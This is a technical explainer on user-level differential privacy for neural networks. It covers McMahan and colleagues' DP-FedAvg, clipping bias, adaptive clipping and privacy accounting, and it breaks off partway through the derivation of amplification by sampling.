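# User-level differential privacy for neural networks: noisy averaging (McMahan et al.) and noisy voting

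## What it means to protect a whole user

User-level differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much all of one person's data can change a trained model. A common example in research on neural networks is the mobile phone keyboard, which uses a neural network called a language model to predict the next word from the words before it. The predictions are best when developers train the model on what people actually type on their phones. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage et al., 2017) uses this as its running example and notes that such text can include passwords, private messages and search queries. Suppose one person types the same unusual phrase several dozen times, perhaps an address with a door code. A model that fits its training data closely may store the phrase and suggest the rest of it to a stranger who types the first few words.

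Experiments support the worry. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted a phrase of eight random words five times into a 500-megabyte collection of Wikipedia text. They drew the words from a vocabulary of 267,735, which allows about 2^144 phrases, too many to guess by luck. They trained many versions of a language model with different settings. The version that predicted text best had memorised the phrase well enough for an attacker to extract it, although some versions of similar quality had memorised it less.

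Text that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be memorised and extractable from the model. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this link as the most widely corroborated result in this literature, and adds that larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions to do so. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also ranks repetition among the strongest factors. Deleting duplicate passages before training helps, but it gives no guarantee about the phrases that remain.

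Developers also can't simply forbid memorisation. Neel and Chang (2023) observe in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* that a model should answer "Providence" when asked for the capital of Rhode Island, and some theoretical work suggests that a model needs some memorisation to be accurate on data with many rare cases. A useful definition of privacy therefore has to separate what a model learns about people in general from what it learns from one person.

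### The definition

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) make that distinction with the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. The finding may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but in their view the study has not leaked the smoker's information. They count a difference as a leak only if the person's own participation causes it, and the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without this smoker.

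Differential privacy turns this comparison into a condition on an algorithm. Take a training procedure M that uses random numbers, so that the same data can yield different models with different probabilities. Take two datasets D and D′ that are *adjacent*, which means that they differ in one protected unit. Let T be any set of possible outcomes, for example all the models that would complete the secret phrase. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every T,

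Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

The presence of one protected unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The condition covers every adjacent pair in both orders, so it also limits how far the unit's presence can lower a probability.

Because ε (epsilon) is in an exponent, its size is easy to misjudge. The largest permitted ratio is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Ignoring δ, if training without a certain person's text would produce a model that completes the phrase with a probability of 1 in 10,000, then including the text keeps that probability below 2.8 in 10,000 at ε = 1 but could raise it to almost 30 percent at ε = 8. These are ceilings, and attacks on trained models usually achieve much less. Even so, protection at ε = 8 depends much more on the worst case not occurring. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and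 colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to the field, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications. It adds a condition, often overlooked by readers, that the protected unit should be a user or each user should contribute no more than one example.

The number δ (delta) is an allowance for exceeding the ratio. To show how small it should be, Ponomareva and colleagues consider a worst case in which the procedure reveals each person's record outright with probability δ. With n people in the dataset, the expected number of exposures is δn, so δ should be far smaller than 1/n. For a million people and δ = 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.001. The Gaussian noise that most private training uses fails more gradually, because where the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger ε still does.

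The guarantee also holds whatever the attacker already knows about the person. Nothing anyone later does with the published model can weaken it, as long as they do not go back to the original data.

### Records and users as the protected unit

The inequality doesn't specify which datasets count as adjacent, and most of the meaning of a stated ε depends on that choice. Under *record-level* privacy, two datasets are adjacent if adding or removing one training example turns one into the other. Under *user-level* privacy, they are adjacent if adding or removing all of one user's examples does so. McMahan and colleagues chose the user-level rule because a sensitive phrase should stay protected even if a person types it several times. Record-level privacy hides whether any single occurrence was in the data, but it gives weaker protection to a phrase that the same user typed many times.

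For text, the definition of a record is also rather arbitrary. A record is usually a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that developers feed to the model as one row of a batch. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that changing this number from 32 to 128 also changes what the same ε and δ protect. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on a setting that people normally tune for speed or accuracy.

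*Plume* (2022), which describes a system for computing private statistics at scale, notes that record-level privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one record, but the attacker may still identify a user who contributed many. The protection also varies between users. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treated each sender of the Enron Corporation's emails as one user. Half of the senders had at most two records in the training data, while the average was 13.2 and the most prolific sender had 5,049. A record-level ε applies in full to a sender with one record but gives much weaker protection to the sender with thousands, whereas a user-level ε is the same for both.

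A smaller technical choice is *how* neighbouring datasets differ. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) sets out both common versions for users: add or drop one user's entire set of records, or replace it with another user's set while the number of users stays fixed. Replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes it as about twice as strong. For example, in a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing one number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. Two values of ε are comparable only if both the unit and the rule for neighbouring datasets match. McMahan and colleagues use the add-or-remove version.

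### Converting a record-level guarantee

Any record-level guarantee already implies some protection for users, through a property called *group privacy*. Suppose that a user contributed k records, and remove them one at a time. Each removal produces an adjacent dataset, so each can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. After k removals the factors have multiplied to e^(kε). The allowances have grown too, because every later factor also multiplies the δ from the steps before it, and their total is

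δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) ≤ k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

A record-level guarantee of (ε, δ) therefore becomes a user-level guarantee of (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ).

McMahan and colleagues dismissed deriving a user-level guarantee from a record-level one as "prohibitive" in a footnote. They gave no figure, but we can calculate one from their experiment. They trained on Reddit posts from 763,430 users, with 1,600 tokens per user, which the model processed in stretches of 10 tokens, or 160 records per user. Suppose record-level training had achieved ε = 1, which most practitioners would regard as strong. The user-level ε would be 160, and the permitted probability ratio would be e^160, or roughly 3 × 10⁶⁹. δ would grow by a factor of about 1.8 × 10⁷¹, so a starting δ of 10⁻⁹ would become about 1.8 × 10⁶². Every procedure satisfies the inequality once δ reaches 1, including one that publishes all the posts.

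Conversely, to guarantee ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ for each user, training would have to guarantee ε = 1/160 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹² for each record. The noise a private method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so this would take at least 160 times as much noise as record-level training at ε = 1, and few models would learn anything with that much noise.

The user-level guarantee is stronger for smaller groups, but still weak. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case with at most 20 examples per user and a record-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. Using a slightly looser factor for δ, they get a user-level ε of 40 and a δ of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. They suggest either using a method that protects users directly or lowering the cap on examples per user.

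The generic conversion uses nothing about the training procedure except its ε and δ. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for the standard record-level training algorithm, because its inner workings are known. The footnote's conclusion therefore holds for the generic conversion with 160 records per user, but not necessarily for every method that starts from records and keeps k small.

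### Noise in proportion to one user's influence

Protecting users directly requires a bound on how much one user can change the quantity that training computes. The *sensitivity* of a computation is the largest change that one protected unit can cause in its result, over all possible datasets. A count of users has a sensitivity of 1, while a sum of arbitrary numbers has infinite sensitivity because there is no limit on how large one user's number can be.

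Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Training consists of many small *updates*, each a long list of changes to the model's internal numbers (its parameters), and in general nobody can say in advance how large an update one person's data might produce. The usual remedy is *clipping*, which scales any update longer than a chosen limit S down to length S. Suppose a developer clips one update from each of about 1,000 users, adds them up and divides by 1,000. One user can then move the result by at most S/1,000, regardless of the number of records k that user contributed.

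The *Gaussian mechanism* hides what influence remains. It adds to every coordinate of the result an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = sensitivity · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

This classical formula applies for ε below 1, and later versions cover larger values. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it gives noise of about 13 times the sensitivity. In the example with 1,000 users, that is 0.013 S per coordinate, and with 10,000 users it falls to 0.0013 S. Larger groups of users therefore need less noise for the same guarantee, if the developer can process them. Gaussian noise suits neural networks because the formula measures sensitivity by the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the change. The main alternative, Laplace noise, depends on the sum of the absolute changes across all coordinates, which can be much larger when there are millions of coordinates.

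Training a model takes many noisy steps, and their combined privacy depends on *composition*. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy. It means that several analyses of the same people's data are still private together if each is private on its own, although the combined guarantee is weaker. In the simplest bound, the values of ε and δ add up, so 5,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each give ε = 50. This bound is pessimistic because some steps produce evidence that a person was in the data and others produce evidence that they were not, and the two partly cancel. A sharper theorem accounts for this cancellation and gives an ε of about 5 for the same 5,000 steps, with an extra δ of 10⁻⁹. Practitioners now use still tighter procedures called privacy accountants. Their total also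 covers the finished model, because the model is computed only from the results of the noisy steps.

### Federated averaging

Clipping and noise work at the level of users only if training produces one update per user. Ordinary training does not, because each batch mixes examples from many people. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced a method that produces one update per user, though its purpose was to train a shared model over slow connections while keeping each person's data on their phone.

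Their method, *federated averaging*, works in rounds. A central server randomly selects a fraction of the phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, in small batches and for one or more passes, and returns the result. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to phones with more examples, to get the starting model for the next round. Because all the copies start from the same model, this is equivalent to averaging the phones' changes and adding that average to the old model. In their experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised training in which each phone computes only a single step.

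Averaging neural networks can work well when they start from the same parameters. In one experiment, two digit-recognition networks shared a starting point and then trained on separate sets of 600 images. Their average had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly. Federated averaging gives the networks a common starting point in every round.

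Keeping data on the phone does not by itself provide differential privacy. "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data", which introduced federated averaging, notes that for a simple model with one parameter per word, the non-zero entries in an update could reveal exactly which words the user had typed. The shared model can also memorise a phrase. Federated averaging helps with user-level privacy because each person sends a single update per round, whether they have 160 records or one, and a developer can clip that update as a whole.

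Researchers have since pursued three approaches to protecting a whole user. McMahan and colleagues' 2017 method, DP-FedAvg, clips each user's update and adds Gaussian noise to the average. In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), developers train separate models on separate portions of the data, have them vote on labels for new examples, add noise to the votes, and train the published model using only the winning labels. The third approach keeps record-level training, caps the number of records per user, and converts the result into a user-level guarantee.

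## The case for adding noise to averaged user updates

DP-FedAvg is federated averaging with four changes. McMahan and colleagues select users at random instead of taking a fixed number per round, clip each user's update, compute the average so that its sensitivity is known, and add Gaussian noise to the result. They mainly argue that a developer with enough users can get privacy by using more computation instead of losing accuracy. The noise needed to hide one user ruins the model when averaging over 100 users but does little harm when averaging over several thousand. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-FedAvg as the de facto algorithm for differentially private federated learning.

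### One round of DP-FedAvg

Before training, the developer chooses the probability q that a user takes part in a round, the clipping limit S and the noise multiplier z. Each user k gets a weight w_k = min(n_k/ŵ, 1), where n_k is the user's number of examples and ŵ is a cap. A user with half as many examples as the cap has weight 1/2, and any user at or above the cap has weight 1. W is the sum of the weights. In the Reddit experiment, every user had the same amount of text, so every weight was 1 and W was the number of users, 763,430.

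A round then has six steps.

1. The server decides for each user separately, with probability q, whether to include them. With q = 100/763,430 the cohort has 100 users on average, but its exact size varies from round to round.
2. Each selected user's device trains a copy of the current model on that user's data. In the Reddit experiment this meant one pass over 1,600 tokens, in 20 batches of 80.
3. After every batch, the device checks how far its copy has moved from the model it started with. If the distance exceeds S, the device pulls the copy back to distance S. The final difference is the user's update Δ_k.
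4. The server multiplies each update by the user's weight, adds up the results and divides by a denominator.
5. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σ equal to z times the sensitivity of the average, and applies the noisy average to the shared model.
6. It records the step in the privacy accountant.

Clipping replaces an update Δ with Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length and S is the maximum length allowed. Many later versions clip only once, at the end of local training. The privacy proof holds either way, because it depends only on the length of the update that reaches the server.

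### Long local training or single gradients

McMahan and colleagues also tested a variant, DP-FedSGD, that changes only the user's part. Each selected user computes one gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters reduces the error fastest) on a batch of their data, multiplies it by the learning rate, clips it and sends it. This might seem the natural choice in a data centre with fast connections, where the developer doesn't need to save on communication.

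McMahan et al. preferred DP-FedAvg's longer local training because every noisy round uses up some privacy. Twenty local batches move the model further than one gradient does, so the model needs fewer rounds, and a larger update also stands out better against noise. In their appendix, DP-FedSGD worked with S = 2 and tolerated noise of about 0.002 per coordinate, while DP-FedAvg worked with S = 15 and tolerated about 0.01. Dividing S by the noise gives a rough estimate of the cohort needed at z = 1, which is 1,000 users for DP-FedSGD and 1,500 for DP-FedAvg (the appendix swaps these two figures). DP-FedSGD is therefore at no disadvantage in a single round, but it takes many more rounds to reach the same accuracy. With 5,000 users per round and z = 1, ε is 3.81 after 3,000 rounds and 8.92 after 20,000, which raises the permitted probability ratio from about 45 to about 7,500.

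Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Voting-Based Approaches for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, doubt that long local training always saves rounds. They show that for a large family of problems with piecewise linear objectives, extra local steps have the same effect as a higher learning rate, and the number of rounds needed to get within α of a solution still grows like 1/α². This is a worst-case result. The original experiments with federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds, which suggests that neural networks do better in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee those savings for a new task.

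### The denominator of the average

The server selects users independently, so the size of the cohort is random. The obvious way to average their updates is to divide the weighted sum by the total weight of the users in the cohort, but adding one user then changes both the sum and the denominator. The effect is normally tiny, but sensitivity is a worst case over all possible cohorts, including the very unlikely ones with only one or two members. If the cohort contains a single user with a very small weight, the average is that user's update, and adding a second user with full weight and an opposite update would move it by almost 2S. In a cohort of 5,000, one user normally moves the average by about S/5,000, so noise that covered the worst case would be 10,000 times larger than the typical case requires.

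McMahan and colleagues give two estimators that avoid this. The first divides by the *expected* total weight:

f_f = Σ w_k Δ_k / (qW).

Adding one user changes the sum by at most S and doesn't change the denominator, so the sensitivity is S/(qW). The estimator is correct on average, although the averaged update is slightly too large in rounds with more users than expected and slightly too small in rounds with fewer. The proof assumes qW is constant, so a developer should fix it before training and not recompute it from the private data.

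The second estimator divides by the actual total weight, but never by less than a floor:

f_c = Σ w_k Δ_k / max(qW_min, Σ w_k).

The estimator with a minimum denominator of qW_min equals the true weighted average whenever the cohort is large enough. Its sensitivity is at most 2S/(qW_min). A new user's own update contributes at most S/(qW_min). Adding the user also raises the denominator by up to 1, which rescales the average of everyone else's updates. That average has norm at most S, so rescaling moves it by at most another S/(qW_min).

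Even with the floor set as high as the expected weight, the second estimator needs twice as much noise as the first. In the Reddit experiment, the two performed equally well without noise, and replacing a fixed cohort of 100 users with a random one made no significant difference. McMahan and colleagues therefore used the fixed denominator in the rest of their work.

McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018) point out in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* that if the cohort is random and the privacy calculation relies on nobody knowing who took part, even the number of participants is sensitive, so the developer may publish it only after adding noise.

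### Clipping the whole update or each layer

The parameters of different layers in a neural network can change by very different amounts. *Flat clipping* treats the whole update as one long vector with a single limit S. *Per-layer clipping* gives each layer j its own limit S_j. If the squares of these limits add up to S², the norm of the whole update is still at most S, so both versions need the same noise. The simplest rule for m layers is S_j = S/√m.

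Suppose a network has two layers, the overall clipping limit S is 15, and a user's update has length 30 in the first layer and length 1 in the second. Flat clipping halves both, to about 15 and 0.5. Per-layer clipping limits each layer to 10.6, so the first layer's update shrinks to 10.6, further than under flat clipping, while the second layer's stays at 1 and most of its limit goes unused.

McMahan and colleagues expected per-layer clipping to be the more natural choice for deep networks, but it helped little in their experiments. Their model was an LSTM, an older design for processing text, with only 1.35 million parameters in 11 groups. For both clipping methods, total clipping limits between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect on training speed.

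Per-layer clipping clearly improved the private model when the network was much larger. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023) trained a 250-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, whose layers differed widely in the size of their updates. The improvement was larger at higher noise levels and larger than in ordinary centralised training. Part of it came from combining per-layer clipping with an optimiser that also adjusts the step size for each layer. The earlier finding that the choice of clipping method hardly matters probably holds only for small, fairly uniform networks.

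McMahan, Andrew and colleagues describe a compromise called *joint clipping*. The developer divides each layer's update by a typical length for that layer, clips the rescaled vector as a whole, and then multiplies each layer by its typical length to restore the original scale. This helps when one part of an update is about a hundred times longer than another but a single user rarely has large values in both. Separate limits would allow for large values in both parts at once, which is rarely needed, and a single noise level would be either too high to preserve the small part or too low to mask the large one.

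### More users per round

The central argument for DP-FedAvg is that larger cohorts need less noise for the same guarantee, as the sensitivity S/(qW) implies. The average update stays about as large because the sum of the updates grows with the cohort.

A developer can use a larger cohort to reduce the noise at a fixed z, or to raise z at a fixed amount of noise. For S = 15 the figures are:

| Expected users per round | Noise σ needed for z = 1 | z achieved with σ = 0.012 |
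|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1,250 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 4 |

McMahan and colleagues first ran experiments with only 100 users per round to find out how much noise they could add without harming training. Noise of 0.024 per coordinate did almost no damage early in training, but later on, noise above about 0.012 did visible damage. With the 100 users and limit of S = 20 in these experiments, z = 1 would have required noise of 0.2, which destroyed the model's accuracy. With 1,250 users and S = 15, z = 1 requires noise of only 0.012. With 5,000 users it requires 0.003, and at that level the model nearly matched the one trained without privacy.

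The private version needs about 60 times as much computation as the non-private baseline. The baseline used 100 users per round for 4,120 rounds, while the private version needs 5,000 users per round for 4,980 rounds. Each of the 763,430 users would take part about 33 times on average in a private run, instead of about once in every two training runs. McMahan and colleagues suggest that starting from a model trained on public text would reduce the computation needed.

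McMahan et al. also used this argument to save computation in their own experiments. If the cohort size affects the model only through the noise on the average, then a run with 100 users and noise of 0.003 should be as accurate as a run with 5,000 users and the same noise. The smaller run has no meaningful privacy, but its accuracy serves as an estimate for the larger run, and the accountant can compute the larger run's ε without any training. The accuracy they report for 5,000 users was estimated this way. To check the assumption, they trained one model with 100 users and another with 1,250, both at S = 15 and σ = 0.012, and the two accuracy curves were almost identical.

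*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) later tested the same assumption on Google's keyboard app. It compared runs with at least 500 users per round and z = 0.54 with runs with at least 6,500 users per round and z = 7. The ratio of z to cohort size is nearly the same in both, so the noise on the average is too. On more than three language tasks, the larger cohort gave similar or slightly better final quality. The runs used DP-FTRL, a later method with correlated noise, but the same scaling argument applies. Together, the two tests support the assumption well for small language models.

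The argument also depends on the developer having enough users. At a fixed z, a larger cohort means that each user takes part more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly as long as the cohort is a small fraction of all users. A company with 10,000 users can't select 5,000 in each round without weakening the guarantee substantially. When the population is large enough, McMahan, Andrew and colleagues generally recommend raising q over clipping harder or adding more noise. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) estimated how many users per round six standard tasks would need to lose less than 5 percent of the model's performance. Assuming a million users for each task and a guarantee of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁹, they found that it would take between 570 and 8,550, depending on the task.

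Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, independently developed nearly the same method and reached a similar conclusion about the number of users. They also clip whole updates and add Gaussian noise to their sum, but they select a cohort of fixed size. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using clients who had 600 images each, mostly of only two digits. At ε = 8, accuracy was 78 percent with 100 clients, 92 percent with 1,000 and 96 percent with 10,000, against 97 percent for a non-private model with 100 clients. The privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds of training with 100 clients, but lasted for 412 rounds with 10,000.

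Geyer and colleagues reused the same images to fill the larger groups, so the improvement came from having more clients to hide among, not from more varied data. They also required a smaller δ for the larger groups, which makes the comparison stricter. However, their guarantee has a gap because they set each round's clipping limit to the median length of the clients' updates and computed that median without noise. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this violates privacy, but they expect the leak to be small.

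### The bias from clipping

Noise has a mean of zero, so its effects partly cancel over many rounds, but the error caused by clipping doesn't cancel. This error is the first objection to DP-FedAvg raised by Zhu and colleagues, who favour voting over averaging. They consider two users, one whose update is longer than the clipping limit S and one whose update is within it. Clipping shortens only the first update, so the average shifts towards the second. They say the clipped average could be zero or even point in the opposite direction to the true average.

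Suppose the model has a single parameter, the clipping bound S is 1, and two users' updates are +3 and −1. The true average is +1, but the clipped updates are +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the model doesn't move. With three users, clipping can make the model move the wrong way. If the updates are +5, −1 and −1, the true average is again +1, but the clipped average is −1/3. This can't happen with two users, because a clipped update is still at least as large in magnitude as the other one.

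McMahan and colleagues write that clipping adds bias and that S should ideally be large enough to leave nearly all updates unchanged, but a larger S requires more noise, so they tuned S. They also tried to make the updates shorter by penalising long ones during local training, but this did not help. Large cohorts help indirectly by allowing a larger S. With 5,000 users and z = 1, a developer who can accept noise of 0.012 could raise S from 15 to 60, and far fewer updates would be clipped.

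The harm from this bias depends on how much the updates vary in length. If all updates have the same length, clipping shortens them by the same factor, so their average keeps its direction and a higher learning rate can make up for the shorter step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, measured the effect of clipping without noise, using a limit of half the average update length. On handwritten digits, clipping lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, by 0.19 points when all users had a similar mix of digits and by 3.60 points when each user had mostly two digits. ResNet-18, a more modern network whose updates were more alike in length, lost only 0.02 and 0.10 points.

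Zhang and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. One comes from the randomness of the batches in each user's training, and users can avoid it by computing each step on all their data. The other comes from differences between users, and they call it unavoidable because it remains even when every user's training is exact.

Their work also weakens the objection by showing that the unclipped average can be wrong too. In one example, three users have ideal values of 4, 1/2 and −1/6 for a single parameter. Their losses differ in steepness, and the total loss is lowest at 0. If each user trains to their own ideal value, plain federated averaging settles at 13/9, or about 1.44, while averaging with a clipping limit of 1 settles at 2/3, which is closer to 0. If each user takes one gradient step instead, plain averaging finds 0 and clipping moves the result to 1/2. Clipping can therefore correct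 some of the error caused by long local training, which Zhu and colleagues' comparison with the plain average doesn't account for.

Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025), in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL*, go further and claim that clipping bias generally prevents DP-FedAvg from converging, even without noise. The example they cite, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a method that clips the whole model, whereas DP-FedAvg clips only the change to it. For linear regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that clipping the change can still reach the best solution with a suitable learning rate and number of local steps. Shulgin and colleagues' criticism of the existing proofs is better supported, because most of those proofs assume a limit on the size of the gradients and so largely exclude the problem by assumption. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*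 (2026), a thesis, still describes the behaviour of private training under clipping bias as poorly understood.

### Adaptive clipping

In practice, nobody knows a good value of S in advance. Andrew and colleagues found typical update lengths ranging from 0.22 to 135 across six tasks. The lengths also change during training. McMahan and colleagues had earlier found that limits of 10 to 12.6 worked well early on, but that lowering the limit to 7.9, and the noise with it, after 4,885 rounds gave better results from then on.

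Andrew and colleagues therefore let the limit follow the updates. The developer chooses a quantile γ, usually 0.5 for the median. Along with the clipped update, each user sends one bit, which is 1 if the update was within the current limit C and 0 if it was too long. The server averages the bits, adds Gaussian noise to get a private estimate b̃ of the fraction within the limit, and adjusts the limit for the next round:

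C ← C · exp(−0.2 · (b̃ − γ)).

The limit C falls when too many updates are within it and rises when too few are. Because the rule multiplies C instead of adding to it, a bad starting value does little lasting harm. When every update is too long, C grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues advise starting low, because starting too high adds a lot of noise to a new model.

Unlike the median in Geyer and colleagues' method, this estimate is covered by the privacy guarantee, and it requires little extra noise because each user adds only one bit. With 100 users per round and an overall z of 1, the noise multiplier on the updates rises by half a percent, to 1.005. In tests at the highest noise level each task could tolerate, clipping at the median matched or nearly matched the best fixed limit on five of six tasks, even though Andrew and colleagues chose that limit with hindsight.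 On the sixth, a logistic regression on Stack Overflow data, clipping at the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed limit scored 56.1, because this task worked best with very aggressive clipping.

This work appeared before Zhu and colleagues' objection and addresses only part of it. Adaptive clipping finds a sensible limit without an extensive search, but a limit at the median still shortens about half of all updates in every round, so the bias from differences between users remains. In the example with updates of +5, −1 and −1, the median length is 1, so adaptive clipping would set the same limit and the model would still move the wrong way. A higher quantile would clip fewer users but require more noise.

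Later results with adaptive clipping have been mixed. At Google, Xu and colleagues found that a fixed limit gave comparable or slightly better models than adaptive clipping and was more reliable with large cohorts. One German model with adaptive clipping made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They still found the method useful in a preliminary run for choosing a fixed limit. For British English, the adaptive limit stabilised, which let them fix the limit at 5. Mehmood and colleagues compared the methods when fine-tuning a billion-parameter language model across 1,000 simulated clients, and the median rule did worse than a fixed limit in every setting. On a sentiment task at ε = 8, with default settings, it reached 82.7 percent accuracy against 84.6 for the fixed limit. They started all methods from the same limit and suspect that this was a poor starting value for the median rule. Their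 own method, which lowers the limit as the model's error on public validation data falls, reached 89.1 percent.

Other researchers are trying to remove the bias itself. With *error feedback*, each user stores a running estimate of their own update and sends only a bounded correction to it, so whatever the bound cuts off in one round can still be sent in later ones. Shulgin and colleagues combine this with a smooth rescaling of the corrections in place of clipping, and prove that their method converges without a limit on the gradients or on the differences between users. They tested it on a small image network. But their algorithm requires every user to compute an update and revise their stored estimate in every round, even if only a few users send anything. With DP-FedAvg, a phone that the server hasn't selected doesn't have to compute or store anything, which matters a great deal when there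 are millions of phones.

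## How the privacy loss is added up over training

McMahan and colleagues report ε = 4.63 at δ = 10⁻⁹ for 5,000 rounds with an expected 5,000 users in each. The privacy accountant computes ε from the chosen δ, the noise multiplier z, the probability q that a round includes a given user, and the number of rounds. The clipping limit S doesn't affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to S.

### The privacy loss of one round

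The accountant keeps track of the *privacy loss*. Let D be a dataset with a certain user and D′ the same dataset without them. If a noisy step M produces the outcome o, the privacy loss is

L = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities when the outcomes are continuous. A loss of 2 means that the outcome was e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the user as without them. A negative loss means that the outcome points towards the user's absence. L is a random variable because the outcome depends on the noise.

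For Gaussian noise, let x be the noisy average along the direction in which the user moves it, measured in units of its sensitivity. Then x is normally distributed with standard deviation z, centred on 0 without the user and on 1 with the user. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, L = (2x − 1)/(2z²). When the user is present, L is normally distributed with mean 1/(2z²) and variance 1/z². At z = 1, a typical result of x = 1 gives a loss of 0.5, and an unlucky x = 3 gives 2.5.

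If L exceeds ε with probability at most δ for every adjacent pair in both orders, the step is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The losses of successive rounds add up, so the accountant calculates how large their sum can plausibly become. Older composition theorems first reduce each round to a single pair of ε and δ, which discards most of the information about the distribution of L and makes the total too high.

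### The moments accountant

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, kept more of the distribution. Their paper introduced the standard record-level method for neural networks, DP-SGD, which clips and noises the gradients of single examples. It also introduced the *moments accountant*, which McMahan and colleagues took over by making a user the sampled unit instead of an example. For a positive number t, define

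K(t) = ln E[e^(tL)].

The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and more so as t grows. The accountant then does three things.

1. For each of many values of t, it computes the largest K(t) that any adjacent pair of datasets could produce in one round.
2. It adds these values over all rounds. The sum is valid even though each round starts from the model that earlier rounds produced, because the bound for a round holds whatever the starting model is.
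3. It converts the sum to ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability that L exceeds ε is at most e^(K(t) − tε). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = (K(t) + ln(1/δ))/t, and the accountant reports the smallest result over all t.

Abadi and colleagues found that values of t up to 32 were enough for their settings. With a sampling probability of 0.01, z = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26. Both values apply to the same training run, and the lower one comes from a better proof. Abadi and colleagues also fixed the noise and the number of steps in advance, because choosing them in response to intermediate results requires a different theorem.

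### Rényi differential privacy and zCDP

Mironov turned this bookkeeping into a privacy definition of its own in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017). The Rényi divergence of order λ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and in the notation above it equals K(λ − 1)/(λ − 1). A method satisfies *Rényi differential privacy* (RDP) of order λ with value r if this divergence is at most r for every adjacent pair. At a fixed order, the values of r add up over rounds. The total converts to ordinary differential privacy with

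ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1),

which is the moments accountant's formula with t = λ − 1.

For Gaussian noise without sampling, K(t) = t(t + 1)/(2z²), so the divergence is λ/(2z²), a straight line in λ. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, built a definition around this case. A method satisfies *zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP) with parameter ρ if its Rényi divergence is at most ρλ at every order above 1. One Gaussian step has ρ = 1/(2z²), and the values of ρ add up as well. Choosing the best order in the conversion formula gives

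ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

A single number, ρ, now describes the privacy loss of the whole run, and it is simple to calculate by hand. One round at z = 1 that includes every user has ρ = 0.5, which converts to ε = 6.9 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

### Amplification by sampling

If all 763,430 users took part in each of the 5,000 rounds, still at z = 1, ρ would be 2,500 and ε would be about 2,955, which is practically no protection. The exact formula for unsampled Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 2,923, so converting ρ to ε adds little to the figure. McMahan and colleagues reduce ε to 4.63 by drawing about 5,000 users at random in each round.

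The argument for a single round takes only a few lines. Let P′ be the probability of some set of outcomes when the user is not in the dataset. If the user is in the dataset, they stay out of the round with probability 1 − q, and the probability of those outcomes is still P′. With probability q they take part, and if the unsampled step is (ε, δ)-private, the probability is then at most e^ε · P′ + δ. Averaging the two cases gives at most

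(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P′ + qδ.

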